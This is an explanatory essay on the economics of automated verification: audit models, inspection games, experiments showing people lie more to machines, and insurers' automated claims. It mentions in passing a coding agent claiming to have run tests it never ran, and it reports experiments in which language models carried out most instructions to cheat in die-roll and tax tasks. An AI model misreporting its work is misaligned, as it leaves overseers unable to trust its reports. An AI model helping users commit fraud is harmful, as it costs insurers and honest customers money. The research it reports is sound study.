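# Automated verification and who bears the cost of AI deception

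## What a check does, and what changes when it becomes cheap

Automated verification is the use of software to decide whether to accept a claim, a document, an identity or a piece of work. Insurers use it to check photographs of damaged cars, lenders to check statements of income, banks to check the passports and faces of new customers, and public agencies to check applications for benefits. Trained people used to do many of these checks. An adjuster would drive out to see the car, for example, or a clerk would telephone an employer. The verifier is the person or system that makes the decision.

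People sometimes lie to verifiers for money, and how often they do depends partly on how likely a check is to catch them and what happens if it does. A check that costs $2 instead of $150 can be run on many more claims, but it may be less likely to catch any given lie, and it can turn away many honest people. The loss from each mistake often falls on someone who had no part in choosing the software.

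The phrase "AI deception" covers two things. People may use AI to fool a verifier, for example by generating a picture of a nonexistent dent or altering the figures on a pay slip. An AI system may also misreport its own work, as when a coding agent claims to have run tests it never ran, or act against its instructions. Some companies use another AI model, called an AI overseer, to review, approve, block or grade what such a system does. An AI overseer is a verifier in the same sense as an insurer's software.

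### Three costs

A verifier makes a false accept when it passes a deceptive submission. As a result, money may go to someone with no right to it, or a bank may open an account for a person who does not exist. A verifier makes a false reject when it refuses an honest submission or treats it as fraud. The honest person may then be paid late, lose an account, or sometimes be accused and fined. The remaining burden is the check itself, which takes money for wages or software, and time from honest claimants, who have to supply documents.

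A stricter verifier lets fewer lies through but refuses more honest people. A more careful verifier makes fewer errors of both kinds but costs more to run. The detection rate is the share of deceptive submissions that a check catches when the verifier applies it. At a detection rate of 60%, the verifier accepts 40% of the false claims it checks. False claims that it never checks also pass, so the detection rate alone does not determine how much fraud gets through.

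The party that first suffers a loss may not be the one left with it. The loss bearer is whoever is left with the loss after all refunds, fines, insurance payments and lawsuits. A liability shift is any law, contract or rule that moves a loss from one party to another.

### Checks that cost money

If checking were free and accurate, a verifier would check everything and nobody would gain by lying. Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) examines what people do when checking costs money. It describes two parties, one of which has an uncertain income, such as a firm with a risky project or a person who wants insurance against a loss. Only that party sees the outcome. The other can learn the truth through an audit, which costs money and is always accurate. Before the outcome, the two agree on when an audit will take place and who will pay what.

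They can agree only to terms that keep the firm's reports honest. The payment must be the same fixed sum for every outcome that isn't audited, because a firm whose payment varied with its own unchecked report would always report the outcome with the lowest payment. When there is an audit, the firm's payment plus the cost of the audit must be less than that sum, or the firm would have no reason to ask for one. Townsend proved that the best such contract requires audits only for outcomes below some cut-off, both when the audit cost rises with the payout and, under further conditions, when it is fixed. Ordinary debt works in roughly this way, since a firm pays its bondholders a set amount and nobody goes through its books unless it declares bankruptcy. The contract also resembles an insurance policy with a deductible, under which small losses produce no claim and need no check.

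Townsend also gave an example in which the audit costs a fixed share of the insurance payment. If the share is zero, the insurer verifies every outcome and covers the whole loss. As the share approaches the full payment, insurance disappears. Besides saving on wages, cheap verification can therefore allow contracts that were previously not worth policing, such as cover for small losses.

Auditing every bad report is wasteful. Townsend showed, in a case with only two possible outcomes, that auditing them with a probability somewhat below one still keeps the firm honest and saves part of the cost. He called this finding "a major criticism of the deterministic scheme", which he used in the rest of his paper. He noted that government agencies time their bank audits somewhat at random, and that the US tax authority is said to pick some of its audits the same way.

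### Deterrence

How rare the audits can become depends on what a liar stands to lose. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated the decision to offend like any other economic choice. A person commits an offence if its expected benefit exceeds what the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. If Y is the income from the offence, p the chance of conviction and f the money equivalent of the punishment, the expected benefit is

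pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

where U converts money into satisfaction. Raising either p or f makes the offence less attractive. The account needs no special theory of the criminal mind, and it applies to tax evasion as readily as to burglary.

Becker then asked how much a society should spend on enforcement. He added up the net damage from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of the punishments themselves, and looked for the probability of conviction (p) and the punishment (f) that minimise the total. The answer is almost never zero crime. Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, explains that both crime and fighting it are costly, so there is an optimal amount of crime. An insurer follows the same logic when it tolerates some padded claims because investigating them would cost more.

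If an offender cares only about average gains, halving the chance of conviction and doubling the fine deters him just as much, and less is spent on police. Taken to its limit, this reasoning implies that the state should catch very few offenders and punish them extremely harshly. Becker objected that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is savage. He also cited work on seven felonies, using data from American states, which found that offences generally responded more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. He took this to mean that offenders on the whole like risk, in which case combining very low detection with very high penalties is no longer the cheapest policy.

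Becker listed fingerprinting, wiretapping, computer control and lie detection among the things that lower the cost of catching offenders. Verification software belongs on that list because it lowers the cost of raising p, the probability of catching an offender. This matters most where f, the punishment, can't be raised far, as when a claimant has no savings, lives abroad or applied in somebody else's name.

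### The inspection game

In Becker's analysis, the authorities set the level of enforcement and offenders respond to it. Often, though, the verifier also responds to the offenders. An insurer that finds no fraud for a year will be tempted to cut its investigators. The inspection game models this interaction. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) defines it as a model in which an inspector verifies that another party, the inspectee, keeps to legal rules. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the subject from arms control problems in the 1960s to later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

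In a simple model, a claimant decides whether to submit a false claim and a verifier decides whether to check, without seeing each other's choice. A false claim brings the claimant a gain g if it passes and a loss F if a check catches it, and honesty brings neither. A check costs the verifier c, catches a false claim with probability d, and saves the verifier s when it does.

If the verifier checks a share p of claims, the chance that it catches any given false claim is pd. The average return on a false claim is then

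(1 − pd)g − pdF = g − pd(g + F)

which comes to zero when **p = g/(d(g + F))**. Above that rate of checking, lying loses money on average. Below it, lying pays.

Let q be the share of claims that are false. Checking a randomly chosen claim costs c and saves qds on average, so it breaks even when **q = c/(ds)**. The verifier does best by checking every claim when q is above that threshold and none when q is below it.

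The two sides settle at this pair of rates because at any other pair, at least one side would have a reason to change. If the verifier checked everything, claimants would stop lying, the checks would find nothing, and the verifier would save money by dropping them. If the verifier checked nothing, everyone would lie. At this pair, neither side has a reason to change, because claimants are indifferent between lying and telling the truth, and the verifier is indifferent between checking and not checking.

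Take a false claim worth $1,500 to the claimant and costing the verifier the same amount, so that g = s = $1,500, and let a caught claimant lose F = $3,000. A human check costs $150 and catches 80% of false claims. A software check costs $2 and catches 60%. The formulas give these results for 100,000 claims:

| | Human check | Software check |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims checked | 41.7% | 55.6% |
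| Share of claims that are false | 12.5% | 0.22% |
| False claims that pass | 8,333 | 148 |
| Money lost on them | $12.5 million | $0.22 million |
| Money spent on checks | $6.25 million | $0.11 million |

The software misses twice as large a share of the false claims it examines, but cheating still falls to about one fifty-sixth of its former level because each check costs less. At $150, a check is worth running only if at least one claim in eight is false, so the verifier checks less often whenever cheating drops below that rate. At $2, a check is worth running even if only one claim in 450 is false.

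Doubling the penalty F to $6,000 lowers the human verifier's checking rate from 41.7% to 25% but leaves the cheating rate at 12.5%, because the formula for cheating, c/(ds), does not contain F. The heavier fine deters claimants at first, but the verifier's checks then find less fraud, so it checks less often until lying is worthwhile again. More false claims now get through, 10,000 instead of 8,333, because the verifier examines fewer of them. The money it saves on checks equals the extra money it loses to fraud.

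This result depends on the verifier being free to check less. Avenhaus and his co-authors point out that an inspector can instead act as a leader, announcing a strategy and committing to it. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study this arrangement in benefits and credit. One of their examples is Supplemental Security Income, an American benefit for people with less than $2,000 in countable assets, where the agency can audit only a fraction of applicants. They prove that if the agency fixes its audit rates in advance and applicants know them, a larger penalty or a cheaper audit can only help the agency.

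With the numbers above, a human verifier that commits to checking just over 41.7% of claims makes lying unprofitable and spends about $6.25 million. Without that commitment, checks and fraud together cost $18.75 million. With the doubled fine, the verifier needs to check only 25% of claims, which costs $3.75 million. Keeping the commitment is hard because it means continuing to pay for audits that find nothing. Software probably makes this easier, since a manager who skips a software check saves only $2.

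### When no amount of checking deters

Even if the verifier checks every claim, a false one returns g − d(g + F) on average, where g is the gain from an undetected false claim, F is the penalty and d is the share of false claims a check catches. Lying is therefore profitable whenever **d is below g/(g + F)**. With g = $1,500 and F = $3,000, the threshold is one third. Software that catches 30% of false claims leaves the average liar $150 better off, so everyone willing to lie for money does so. Making the check cheaper doesn't deter them, because the verifier already checks every claim. The verifier may still find the software worth buying, because when every claim is false, each $2 check saves an average of $450.

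Here the size of the penalty does matter. Das and colleagues mention that Virginia makes a driver who evades a toll pay the toll plus a fee of up to $100. For a $5 toll and the full fee, the threshold is 5/105, or just under 5%, which even a very poor camera would meet. If a verifier can only refuse the claim, F is zero, the threshold rises to 100%, and no imperfect check deters a person who can apply again.

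The model assumes that all claimants have the same gain, the same fear of loss and no scruples, although many people stay honest when they could gain by lying (and experiments have tested whether they are as reluctant to lie to a machine). It also assumes that both sides know all the numbers. The 12.5% and the 0.2% are therefore poor forecasts for any actual insurer, but the direction of the effects is more likely to hold.

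The most harmful assumption in practice is that d is known and constant. A company usually measures its software's detection rate on frauds that somebody has already found. When claimants get better tools for forging photographs, d falls, and the company's records may not show it, because a successful fraud looks like an honest claim. Suppose the number of frauds caught drops by half in a year. The company can't tell from that count whether fraud halved while d stayed at 60%, or fraud held steady while d fell to 30%, below the threshold. The problem is harder when the liar and the checker are both trained AI models, since training either one can change d.

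### Honest people among the flags

The inspection game doesn't include honest claimants whom the verifier refuses, but a separate calculation shows how many there could be. Suppose 2% of 100,000 claims are false, and software flags 60% of the false claims and, by mistake, 1% of the honest ones. It flags 1,200 of the 2,000 false claims and passes the other 800. It also flags 980 of the 98,000 honest claims, so about 45% of the claims it flags are honest.

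The result surprises people because a 1% error rate sounds small, but that 1% applies to a group 49 times as large as the group of liars. The base rate, which is the share of false claims among all claims, matters as much as the quality of the software.

If each claim is worth $1,500, the 800 false accepts cost $1.2 million, running the software costs $200,000, and the 980 false rejects keep $1.47 million from people entitled to it. In this example, the false rejects are the largest of the three costs and the easiest for the verifier to overlook. It could record 2,180 refused claims and $3.27 million saved, even though almost half of that money was owed to honest people.

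Deterrence makes the flags even less trustworthy, even if the software is as accurate as before. If cheating fell to the 0.22% of the worked example, software that examined all 100,000 claims would flag about 133 liars and 998 honest people, so nearly nine in ten flags would be wrong.

One remedy is to have a person review each flagged claim before anyone acts on it. Das and colleagues describe a system like this, in which AI selects a limited number of applicants for people to audit. At $150 per review, checking 2,180 flagged claims costs $327,000, which is more than the software costs but far less than the $15 million needed for people to check every claim. If an agency skips the review, claimants have to do that work through appeals, and some of them give up.

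False rejects also weaken deterrence, because a person who risks punishment either way has less reason to tell the truth. If the verifier checks every claim and wrongly fines a share f of honest claimants the same $3,000 as the liars it catches, the detection threshold rises from g/(g + F) to (g + fF)/(g + F). The threshold rises only from 33.3% to 34% at f = 1%, but reaches 46.7% at f = 20%.

### One weakness, many claims

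The calculations so far treat checks as independent, so a detection rate of 60% gives every false claim a 60% chance of discovery. This describes a large office of human adjusters fairly well, because they differ in experience and suspicion, and a trick that fools one may fail with the next. Software, however, tends to give the same answer to the same input. If a certain style of forged invoice passes once, it will generally keep passing, at every company that bought the same product. Mistakes that two checkers, or a checker and the system it checks, tend to make on the same items are called correlated errors.

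Software that misses the same forgeries every time can deter a single fraud but make repeated fraud profitable. Suppose a fraudster invents one forgery and submits it up to 100 times under different names, stopping when caught. Every claim is checked, each success gains $1,500, and getting caught costs $3,000. If human adjusters each have an independent 80% chance of noticing the forgery, an average of 0.25 claims succeed before one is caught, and the fraudster loses about $2,600 on average. Now suppose software always catches 60% of forgery types and never catches the rest. A single attempt loses $1,200 on average, which deters anyone who plans to cheat once. But a repeat offender has a 40% chance of having a forgery that always works, worth $150,000 over 100 claims, and a 60% chance of losing $3,000 on the first try, for an average profit of $58,200.

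Searching for such a weakness is even easier when failed attempts carry no penalty. Someone who tries five unrelated types of forgery on this software has a 92% chance of getting at least one through. They can then sell the method to people who could not have found it themselves.

Uniformity also helps the defender. One software fix closes the gap in every office at once, while retraining a thousand adjusters takes months. A hundred copies of one forgery leave a pattern that investigators can find if they compare claims. The damage a weakness does therefore depends heavily on how fast someone notices it, and on whether they have any reason to look.

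### How a loss reaches its bearer

Suppose a lender's software accepts a forged pay slip and the borrower disappears with the money. The lender bears the loss first. A contract may shift it, for instance if the software supplier promised to pay for errors, but suppliers may also use the contract to cap what they owe. If the lender has insurance, the insurer pays and recovers the money through premiums from all its customers. If the government guaranteed the loan, taxpayers pay. If the forger used a real person's name, that person may face demands for a debt they never took on, and whether they can pass that harm back to the lender depends on the law.

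The law has two main ways of doing so. Under negligence, a party pays if it took less than reasonable care. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) explain the American judge Learned Hand's test, under which a party is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Under strict liability, the party pays however careful it was. Courts then need to establish only the size of the damage, and the party that pays has reason to look for better precautions. But a victim who can count on full compensation has little reason to be careful.

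Cheap checks change what counts as reasonable care. When 2% of claims are false and $1,500 is at stake in each, a human check costs $150 per claim and prevents an average loss of $24, so a firm may skip it under Hand's test. A software check costs $2 and prevents an average loss of $18, so a firm that skips it would be negligent under the same test.

Losses from false rejects, by contrast, fall on the honest claimant and stay there unless that person complains or sues. Schäfer and Schönenberger note that when only a fraction of victims recover their losses, the party that caused the harm takes too little care, and that courts could correct for this by multiplying the damages. If half of the victims sue, the award should double. Few people would go to court over a wrongly refused claim of $1,500, so the multiple might have to be much higher.

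The most influential answer to who should bear a loss comes from Guido Calabresi, an American law professor and judge, in his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*. The book treats the main function of accident law as reducing "the sum of the costs of accidents and the costs of avoiding accidents" (quoted in Posner 2005, *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*). Where one party acting alone could prevent the harm, the loss should fall on whichever party could do so at the lowest cost, the "cheapest cost avoider". Schäfer and Schönenberger explain that if bargaining cost nothing, the parties would arrange this themselves, whoever the law made liable. They usually cannot bargain in advance, so the court has to assign the loss to the party that would have agreed to take the precaution. For the forged pay slip, the candidates include the lender, the employer who could confirm the salary, and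 the software supplier, which might fix the weakness once for all its customers. The person whose name the forger used could do very little to prevent the fraud.

The cheapest preventer is often hard to identify. Calabresi (2005), in *Neologisms Revisited*, ranks the possible approaches by how much the authorities need to know. Outright prohibition requires the most knowledge, fault requires somewhat less, and choosing the party best placed to decide requires less still. Putting the loss on someone who can find that party requires the least. He adds that bankruptcy law leaves losses with lenders unless they "blow the whistle early", which gives them a reason to watch. Posner objects that Calabresi condemned negligence law in 1970 without studying how it worked in practice, and that later research found that it does reduce accidents. Calabresi largely accepts the point about evidence, and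 his later view is that the best approach for a given setting is an empirical question.

Who bears the loss also affects how much cheating occurs, because a liability shift changes s, the saving to the verifier in the inspection game. If a public guarantee covers 90% of every false accept, the verifier loses $150 instead of $1,500, and cheating under the $2 software check rises from 0.22% to 2.2%. The human check costs $150 but now saves the verifier at most $120, even if every claim is false. A verifier that considers only its own costs therefore stops checking altogether, and the guarantor pays 90% of the resulting losses.

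## Do people lie more to a machine that checks them?

In the inspection game, a claimant weighs the gain from lying against the chance of getting caught and the penalty, and it doesn't matter whether a person or a program does the checking. But many people also dislike lying, and part of that dislike seems to depend on who is listening. If that part disappears when the listener is software, some people who were honest with an adjuster will lie to the program, even if both catch the same share of lies.

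To include this effect in the model, let m be the amount a claimant would pay to avoid the discomfort of lying to a person. When the verifier checks every claim, a false one returns g − m − d(g + F) on average, so lying stops being worthwhile once the detection rate d exceeds (g − m)/(g + F). With the earlier gain of $1,500 and penalty of $3,000, and an invented value of $300 for m, a human verifier has to catch more than 26.7% of lies to make lying unprofitable, compared with 33.3% for a machine that causes no discomfort.

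### When nobody can detect the lie

*Honesty in the Digital Age* (Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche, 2018) reports two experiments with 848 participants recruited through two universities in Zurich. In the first, 468 people tossed a coin ten times, mostly at home, and reported the results. Each winning toss earned them 2 Swiss francs, or about $2. Nobody else saw the coin, so nobody could detect an individual lie, but an honest group would report about 50% wins. If a group reports that a share p of its tosses won, its members have reported a share 2p − 1 of their losing tosses as wins.

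People who reported to an experimenter in a Skype voice call misreported 7.6% of their losing tosses, while those who typed their results into an online form misreported 23.4%. At these rates, the experimenters overpaid each caller by about 0.76 francs and each form user by about 2.34 francs.

Two further conditions, designed to separate the effect of the machine from that of writing, showed that people were more honest with a live person and that a human voice alone made little difference. Participants who typed their results to a live experimenter in a chat misreported 11.8%, which did not differ significantly from the phone calls. Those who spoke to an automated line that played the experimenter's recorded voice misreported 20.2%, close to the figure for the form.

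People also told bigger lies to machines. Luck alone would give 5.5% of people eight or more wins, but 8.4% of participants who dealt with a person and 20.9% of those who dealt with a machine reported that many. Reports of six or seven wins were about equally common in both groups. Maréchal and colleagues conclude that people want to look honest even to a stranger who can't prove they lied. Fear of punishment is a less likely explanation, because participants who disliked risk cheated about as much as the others.

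In the second experiment, 380 new participants reported ten tosses through a form, then chose whether to report another ten by call or form. About half chose each. For each additional win they had claimed in the first round, participants were 3.8 percentage points more likely to choose the form. Maréchal and colleagues suggest that companies could offer customers both channels and focus audits on those who avoid talking to a person. But choosing the form is a weak signal of lying. Someone who claimed ten wins was only about 19 percentage points more likely to choose it than someone who claimed five, and a company that audited everyone who preferred the form would audit about half its customers.

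### When the verifier can punish

Insurers and lenders can sometimes catch a lie, which changes the decision whether to lie. Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025), in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, added detection and punishment to an experiment of this kind. In December 2023, 170 students at Paderborn University in Germany each privately drew a card numbered from 1 to 6 from an urn and were asked to type in its number. They could win €15 times the number they reported, up to €90. The students did not know that 95 of the 100 cards were twos. Nearly everyone drew a two, and the researchers could tell who had lied by counting the cards left in the urn.

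Before paying a prize, the verifier held up to two lotteries. It first drew a number from 1 to 10 and looked at the winner's card if the draw was no higher than the report. A reported six therefore had a 60% chance of a check, and a reported three had a 30% chance. If the card did not match, the verifier drew again, from 1 up to the reported number. The liar kept the full prize if this second draw was no higher than the true card, and otherwise received only €7.50 times the true number. For a report r and a true card a, the chance of punishment was

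(r/10) × (r − a)/r = (r − a)/10

or ten percentage points for every number added.

A student holding a two could win €30 by telling the truth. Reporting a six gave a 60% chance of €90 and otherwise paid €15, for an average of €60. Smaller lies averaged €42, €51 and €57. In inspection game terms, the largest lie gained €60 if it passed and lost €15 if it failed, so the verifier would have had to catch 80% of such lies to deter them, but it caught and punished 40%.

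The experimenter ran the lotteries with numbered balls for some students, and a computer program ran them with the same odds for others. Some students in each group knew the rules. The rest knew only that a person or a machine would decide whether to look at the card and whether to cut the prize.

| | Person, rules disclosed | Machine, rules disclosed | Person, rules secret | Machine, rules secret |
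|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 48 | 41 | 43 | 38 |
| Honest | 52.1% | 51.2% | 60.5% | 42.1% |
| Lied, but not to the maximum | 35.4% | 39.0% | 18.6% | 10.5% |
| Lied to the maximum | 12.5% | 9.7% | 20.9% | 47.4% |
| Average overstatement, honest students included | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Average overpayment per report | €10 | €11 | €10 | €17 |

When students knew the rules, they behaved almost the same whether a person or a machine checked them. When they didn't, 47.4% told the biggest lie possible when the machine checked them, compared with 20.9% when the person did. The size of the lies changed more clearly than the share of students who lied at all. That share ranged from 39.5% to 57.9%, but the groups were so small that chance could easily produce such differences.

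The last row of the table applies the lottery's odds to every report, as if each student had won. Secrecy nearly doubled the average overstatement but raised the machine's overpayment by only somewhat more than half, because the verifier punished large lies more often than small ones.

Protte and Mir Djawadi had expected that keeping the odds of detection secret might push students either to be honest or to lie for the full €90. A student who knows the odds can choose a lie with a tolerable risk. Without them, a small lie may be no safer than a large one, so anyone who decides to lie may as well ask for the full amount. This reasoning applies to human verifiers too, so it doesn't explain why students lied more boldly to the machine. To explain that, the researchers point to people's concern about how they look to others. *Would I lie to you?* (Biener and Waeber, 2024), which they cite, found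 that people reported private random draws more honestly to a human than to a chatbot. Another possibility is that students expected an unexplained program to catch fewer lies. Students weren't asked how likely they thought detection was, though between 83% and 91% of each group considered humans the more error-prone verifiers.

The samples are small. The human–machine comparison under secret rules is based on the size of the lies told by 17 and 22 people, and its p-value of 0.044 is just under the usual limit of 0.05. (A p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect.) The evidence for a difference between a machine with disclosed rules and one with secret rules is stronger, with a p-value below 0.0001 among liars and 0.021 with the honest students included. Results for person and machine were similar under disclosed rules, but a moderate difference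 could have gone undetected.

Only one student in each of the ten sessions won a prize, and the others went home with €7.50. With about 17 students in a session, the extra €30 that the largest lie earned a winner on average was worth less than €2 to each student before the winner was chosen. Economists often pay participants this way, and Protte and Mir Djawadi cite evidence that people behave similarly when everyone is paid, but the stakes were lower than a €90 prize suggests. A human also looked at the card in the machine conditions, and the remaining embarrassment may have narrowed the gap.

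Two tax experiments where lies could be detected also found more lying to machines. Mutzner, Oberhauser and colleagues (2023), in *Evading the algorithm*, had 300 people play 15 rounds of an inspection game online, and players evaded more tax when they believed the inspector was automated. They had to guess each round whether the inspector would look, so they were closer to the Paderborn students who did not know the rules. Murakami and Taguchi (2022), in *Does machine interaction encourage tax compliance?*, designed their game so that a taxpayer who cared only about money would report the same income to a human auditor and a computer, but participants declared less to the computer.

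How the machine is described can also matter. Once players in the 15-round game had met different inspectors, they evaded less when the inspector was described as a "complex AI" than when it was described as a "simple algorithm". In *Unethical Consumer Behavior Following Artificial Intelligence Agent Encounters*, which combines a field study with four experiments, customers behaved worse towards an AI agent presented as a servant than towards one presented as a partner.

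### Letting a machine tell the lie

A person can also have an AI system make the report, so that the machine delivers any lie and a human may be the one checking it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked 597 people to report ten die rolls, each worth 1 to 6 cents depending on the number reported. Among those who reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest.

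The others had to use a machine, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it. About 75% stayed honest when they had to write down which number the machine should report for each roll, compared with about 50% when they chose a set of examples for the machine to learn from, and about 15% when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". In a second study of 801 people, the results were much the same among those who chose to delegate.

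The discomfort of spelling out the lie seems to disappear here. Someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to write "report a six when the die shows a three". Similarly, a borrower who asks an AI assistant for the largest possible loan might cause it to misstate their income without typing a false figure.

In later experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a human agent or a language model. In the die-roll task, they asked both for dishonesty about equally often. In a tax task, they wanted the human to declare 85.0% of their income and the machine 82.9%. The agents differed far more in whether they complied. Humans carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task. Köbis and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5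 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which newer models have since replaced, so the rates may differ today. Compliance fell most when an explicit ban on misreporting was added to the end of the user's instructions.

Delegating tasks to AI can increase fraud even if people are no more inclined to cheat. An accountant may refuse to help a dishonest taxpayer, and an AI assistant may be less likely to refuse.

### From students to policyholders and borrowers

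These games deserve some weight because people who cheat in the laboratory also tend to break rules elsewhere. Maréchal and colleagues list studies in which cheating at coin tosses predicted breaches of prison rules, misbehaviour at school, absence from work, fare dodging and the watering down of milk. These studies do not show that the difference in cheating between human and machine verifiers also appears outside the laboratory.

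The rates of lying in these experiments certainly don't carry over to other settings. Only 5% of people lied about their own die rolls for a few cents, while about half of the Paderborn students lied for a chance at a much larger prize. A student caught lying still left with money, whereas a policyholder caught lying may lose cover or face prosecution. The Paderborn verifier also never punished an honest report, so the experiment cannot show how people respond to software that sometimes rejects honest reports.

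In *No one is watching*, Espartel, Rohden and Araújo (2026) studied a situation closer to insurance. They asked 94 British adults about Sam, whose airline had lost luggage worth £500 and accepted claims of up to £1,500 without proof. Participants expected Sam to claim £726 on average if an employee handled the case and £807 if an AI agent did. In two further studies, people were more inclined to keep a mistaken £200 discount when they dealt with an AI agent than with a human. In one of these, the researchers told some participants that the company often audited its discounts. The gap between human and AI was about as large in this group as among participants who expected the mistake to go undiscovered.

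Espartel and colleagues argue that the risk of detection reduces the effect among people with a weak moral identity, but the statistical support is thin. The three basic differences between human and AI have p-values between 0.034 and 0.048, and all the choices were hypothetical.

The effect in practice probably depends on what the software replaces. In the Zurich experiment, people became more honest when they reported to a live person, so honesty may fall when software replaces an adjuster's visit or an interview with a loan officer. Replacing a clerk who reads web forms probably matters less, because many policyholders and borrowers already never meet that clerk. The experiments studied ordinary people tempted to exaggerate, so they provide very little evidence about organised groups that submit forged claims for a living.

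Software may also catch more lies than the people it replaces, but the Paderborn experiment kept the odds of being caught equal. The IGC, an economics research centre, cites work in Italy where detected evasion rose by 38% when an algorithm chose cases to replace the least productive 10% of tax audits. A gain of that size could outweigh some loss of honesty.

### Secret rules

Tax authorities have long relied on secrecy. Murakami and Taguchi cite a 1984 court case in which the American tax authority counted "the uncertainty in the minds of the taxpayers" among its tools for promoting compliance. The authority also keeps secret the formula it uses to select returns for audit. Italy, by contrast, adopted an audit rule in 1998 and disclosed part of what went into it.

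Secrecy helps most when people could easily exploit the rule if they knew it. If an insurer announces that it pays claims under $1,000 without a check, it can expect many claims for $990. If it lists the signs of photo editing that its software checks for, forgers will remove them. The Paderborn rule had no such loophole, since every number added to a lie raised the risk by the same ten points. The experiment therefore probably understates how much secrecy would help a real insurer.

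The study suggests that secrecy's effect on overpayment depends on who checks. With a human verifier, secrecy left the average overpayment at about €10, because larger lies offset a slightly smaller number of liars. With a machine, secrecy raised it from €11 to €17. Protte and Mir Djawadi recommend disclosing the rules of automated checks. Where the rules are complex or ambiguous, they suggest returning to human checkers if the fraud avoided would cover the wages. The 81 students who faced secret rules are limited evidence for these recommendations, but an organization that automates a secret check has reason to monitor the size of claims as well as their number, and to examine large ones more often.

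The students who knew the rules knew how likely a check was and the penalty for a caught lie. An insurer could publish the same facts without revealing what its software looks for. It could say, for instance, that it examines one small claim in ten and every large one. This would also commit it to an audit rate in advance, as the agency does in the model by Das and colleagues.

Publishing the odds deters people only if the odds are bad for liars. In the Paderborn experiment, students could work out from the disclosed rules that lying paid, and about half of them lied. Whoever runs a verifier with equally weak checks has a reason to keep its odds secret. Disclosure should work best when people know that a lie will lose them money on average, but the experiment didn't test that condition.

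## Insurance claims settled from photographs

Car and home insurers increasingly ask policyholders to photograph damage themselves, and software then decides whether to pay some simple claims. Unlike an adjuster who collects evidence in person, the software relies on what the claimant chooses to send, so a dishonest claimant may need only a convincing picture.

### From the driveway to the app

In the older process, a driver telephones her insurer to say that somebody dented her door in a car park. A clerk confirms that her policy covers the damage, and an adjuster inspects the car some days later. The adjuster takes photographs, asks what happened and looks for signs that the story is wrong, such as rust in a supposedly new scratch or a dent at the wrong height for a bumper. The adjuster then prices the repair, and the insurer pays, refuses or passes the file to its fraud investigators.

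In a typical app, the driver describes the accident and uploads photographs from several angles. Software identifies the damaged parts, classifies each as needing repair or replacement, and adds up the cost of parts, paint and labour. Another program gives the claim a fraud score based on factors such as the driver's earlier claims, the age of the policy and traces of editing in the pictures. The insurer pays if the estimate is below a set limit and the score is low; otherwise an employee takes over the claim.

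To fool an adjuster about a dent, a claimant usually has to damage a car. Image editing removes that expense, which changes the inspection game in the same way as removing the discomfort of lying to a person. With the earlier gain of $1,500 and penalty of $3,000, a fraud that costs $400 to stage becomes unprofitable once the verifier catches 24.4% of false claims. If staging costs nothing, the verifier has to catch 33.3%.

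Lemonade, an American insurer that sells almost all its policies through software, describes its claims process in its 2025 annual report (*Form 10-K*). A customer reports the loss to a claims bot, records a video explaining it, adds receipts or sometimes a police report, and enters bank details. The bot takes 96% of first reports without an employee. By the end of 2025, software handled about 55% of claims from start to finish. When a claim raises concerns or the bot has no authority to settle it, the bot assigns it to an employee based on specialty, workload and schedule.

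Claimants who lie must do so aloud in the video. In the Zurich experiment, speaking to a recorded voice did little to make people more honest, so any deterrent effect probably depends on the chance that an employee will watch. Lemonade also asks customers to name a charitable cause and donates some money each year, because it believes people will exaggerate less if a charity might lose money. The company calls this idea "new and untested". It has donated just over $12 million since 2017, and its board can decide to give nothing, so one exaggerated claim costs the charity very little.

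Allianz, a German insurer, automates small pet insurance claims in Germany. An owner uploads a document such as a vet's invoice, and software reads it and compares the date and policy number with the company's records. The software sends uncertain cases to employees. According to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, this process settled 49.7% of the German pet claims in 2025 without anyone stepping in, and simple claims were paid within a few hours.

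In Australia, Allianz uses seven AI agents for claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for food that spoils in a power cut. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* follows an invented customer who loses food worth 250 dollars. One agent plans the work and another monitors data security. Two more confirm that the policy covers spoiled food and that there was severe weather at the right place and time. Another looks for signs of fraud, a payout agent calculates the payment, and an audit agent writes a summary for an employee, who decides whether to pay. The agents finish in less than five minutes, and the whole process takes less than a day instead of about a week.

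The weather check is harder to fool than a check of a photograph, because the claimant doesn't supply the evidence. But it can only establish that a storm happened, so a neighbour whose freezer was empty would pass it too.

Allianz's Australian system sends every possible rejection to an experienced claims handler, which protects honest customers from the program's mistakes. Lemonade's bot, by contrast, can pay or decline a claim within seconds.

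### What the insurer saves

Lemonade's *Shareholder Letter Q4 2025* puts the average cost of handling a pet claim at $44 in 2021 and $14 in 2025. The drop is much smaller than the one from $150 to $2 in the earlier worked example, partly because the average includes claims that employees still handle.

Lemonade's *Shareholder Letter Q2 2026* (2026) reports that handling claims across the whole company took 13% of premiums in the third quarter of 2022 and 5% in the second quarter of 2026. It gives an industry average of about 9%. Lemonade's average customer pays $433 a year, so handling claims costs about $22 per customer, compared with about $39 at the industry's rate. This comparison somewhat overstates Lemonade's efficiency, because the company sells a lot of pet and renters' insurance, where claims tend to be simple. Its rate for car insurance was 7%.

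The $17 difference is small compared with the claims themselves. Claims and the cost of handling them took 60% of premiums in that quarter, and the claims alone took roughly 55%, or $238 per customer. If automation led Lemonade to overpay claims by more than about 7%, the overpayments would exceed the $17 it saves per customer. The company lists overpayment among its business risks, warning that its algorithms may "overpay claims that are made by our customers".

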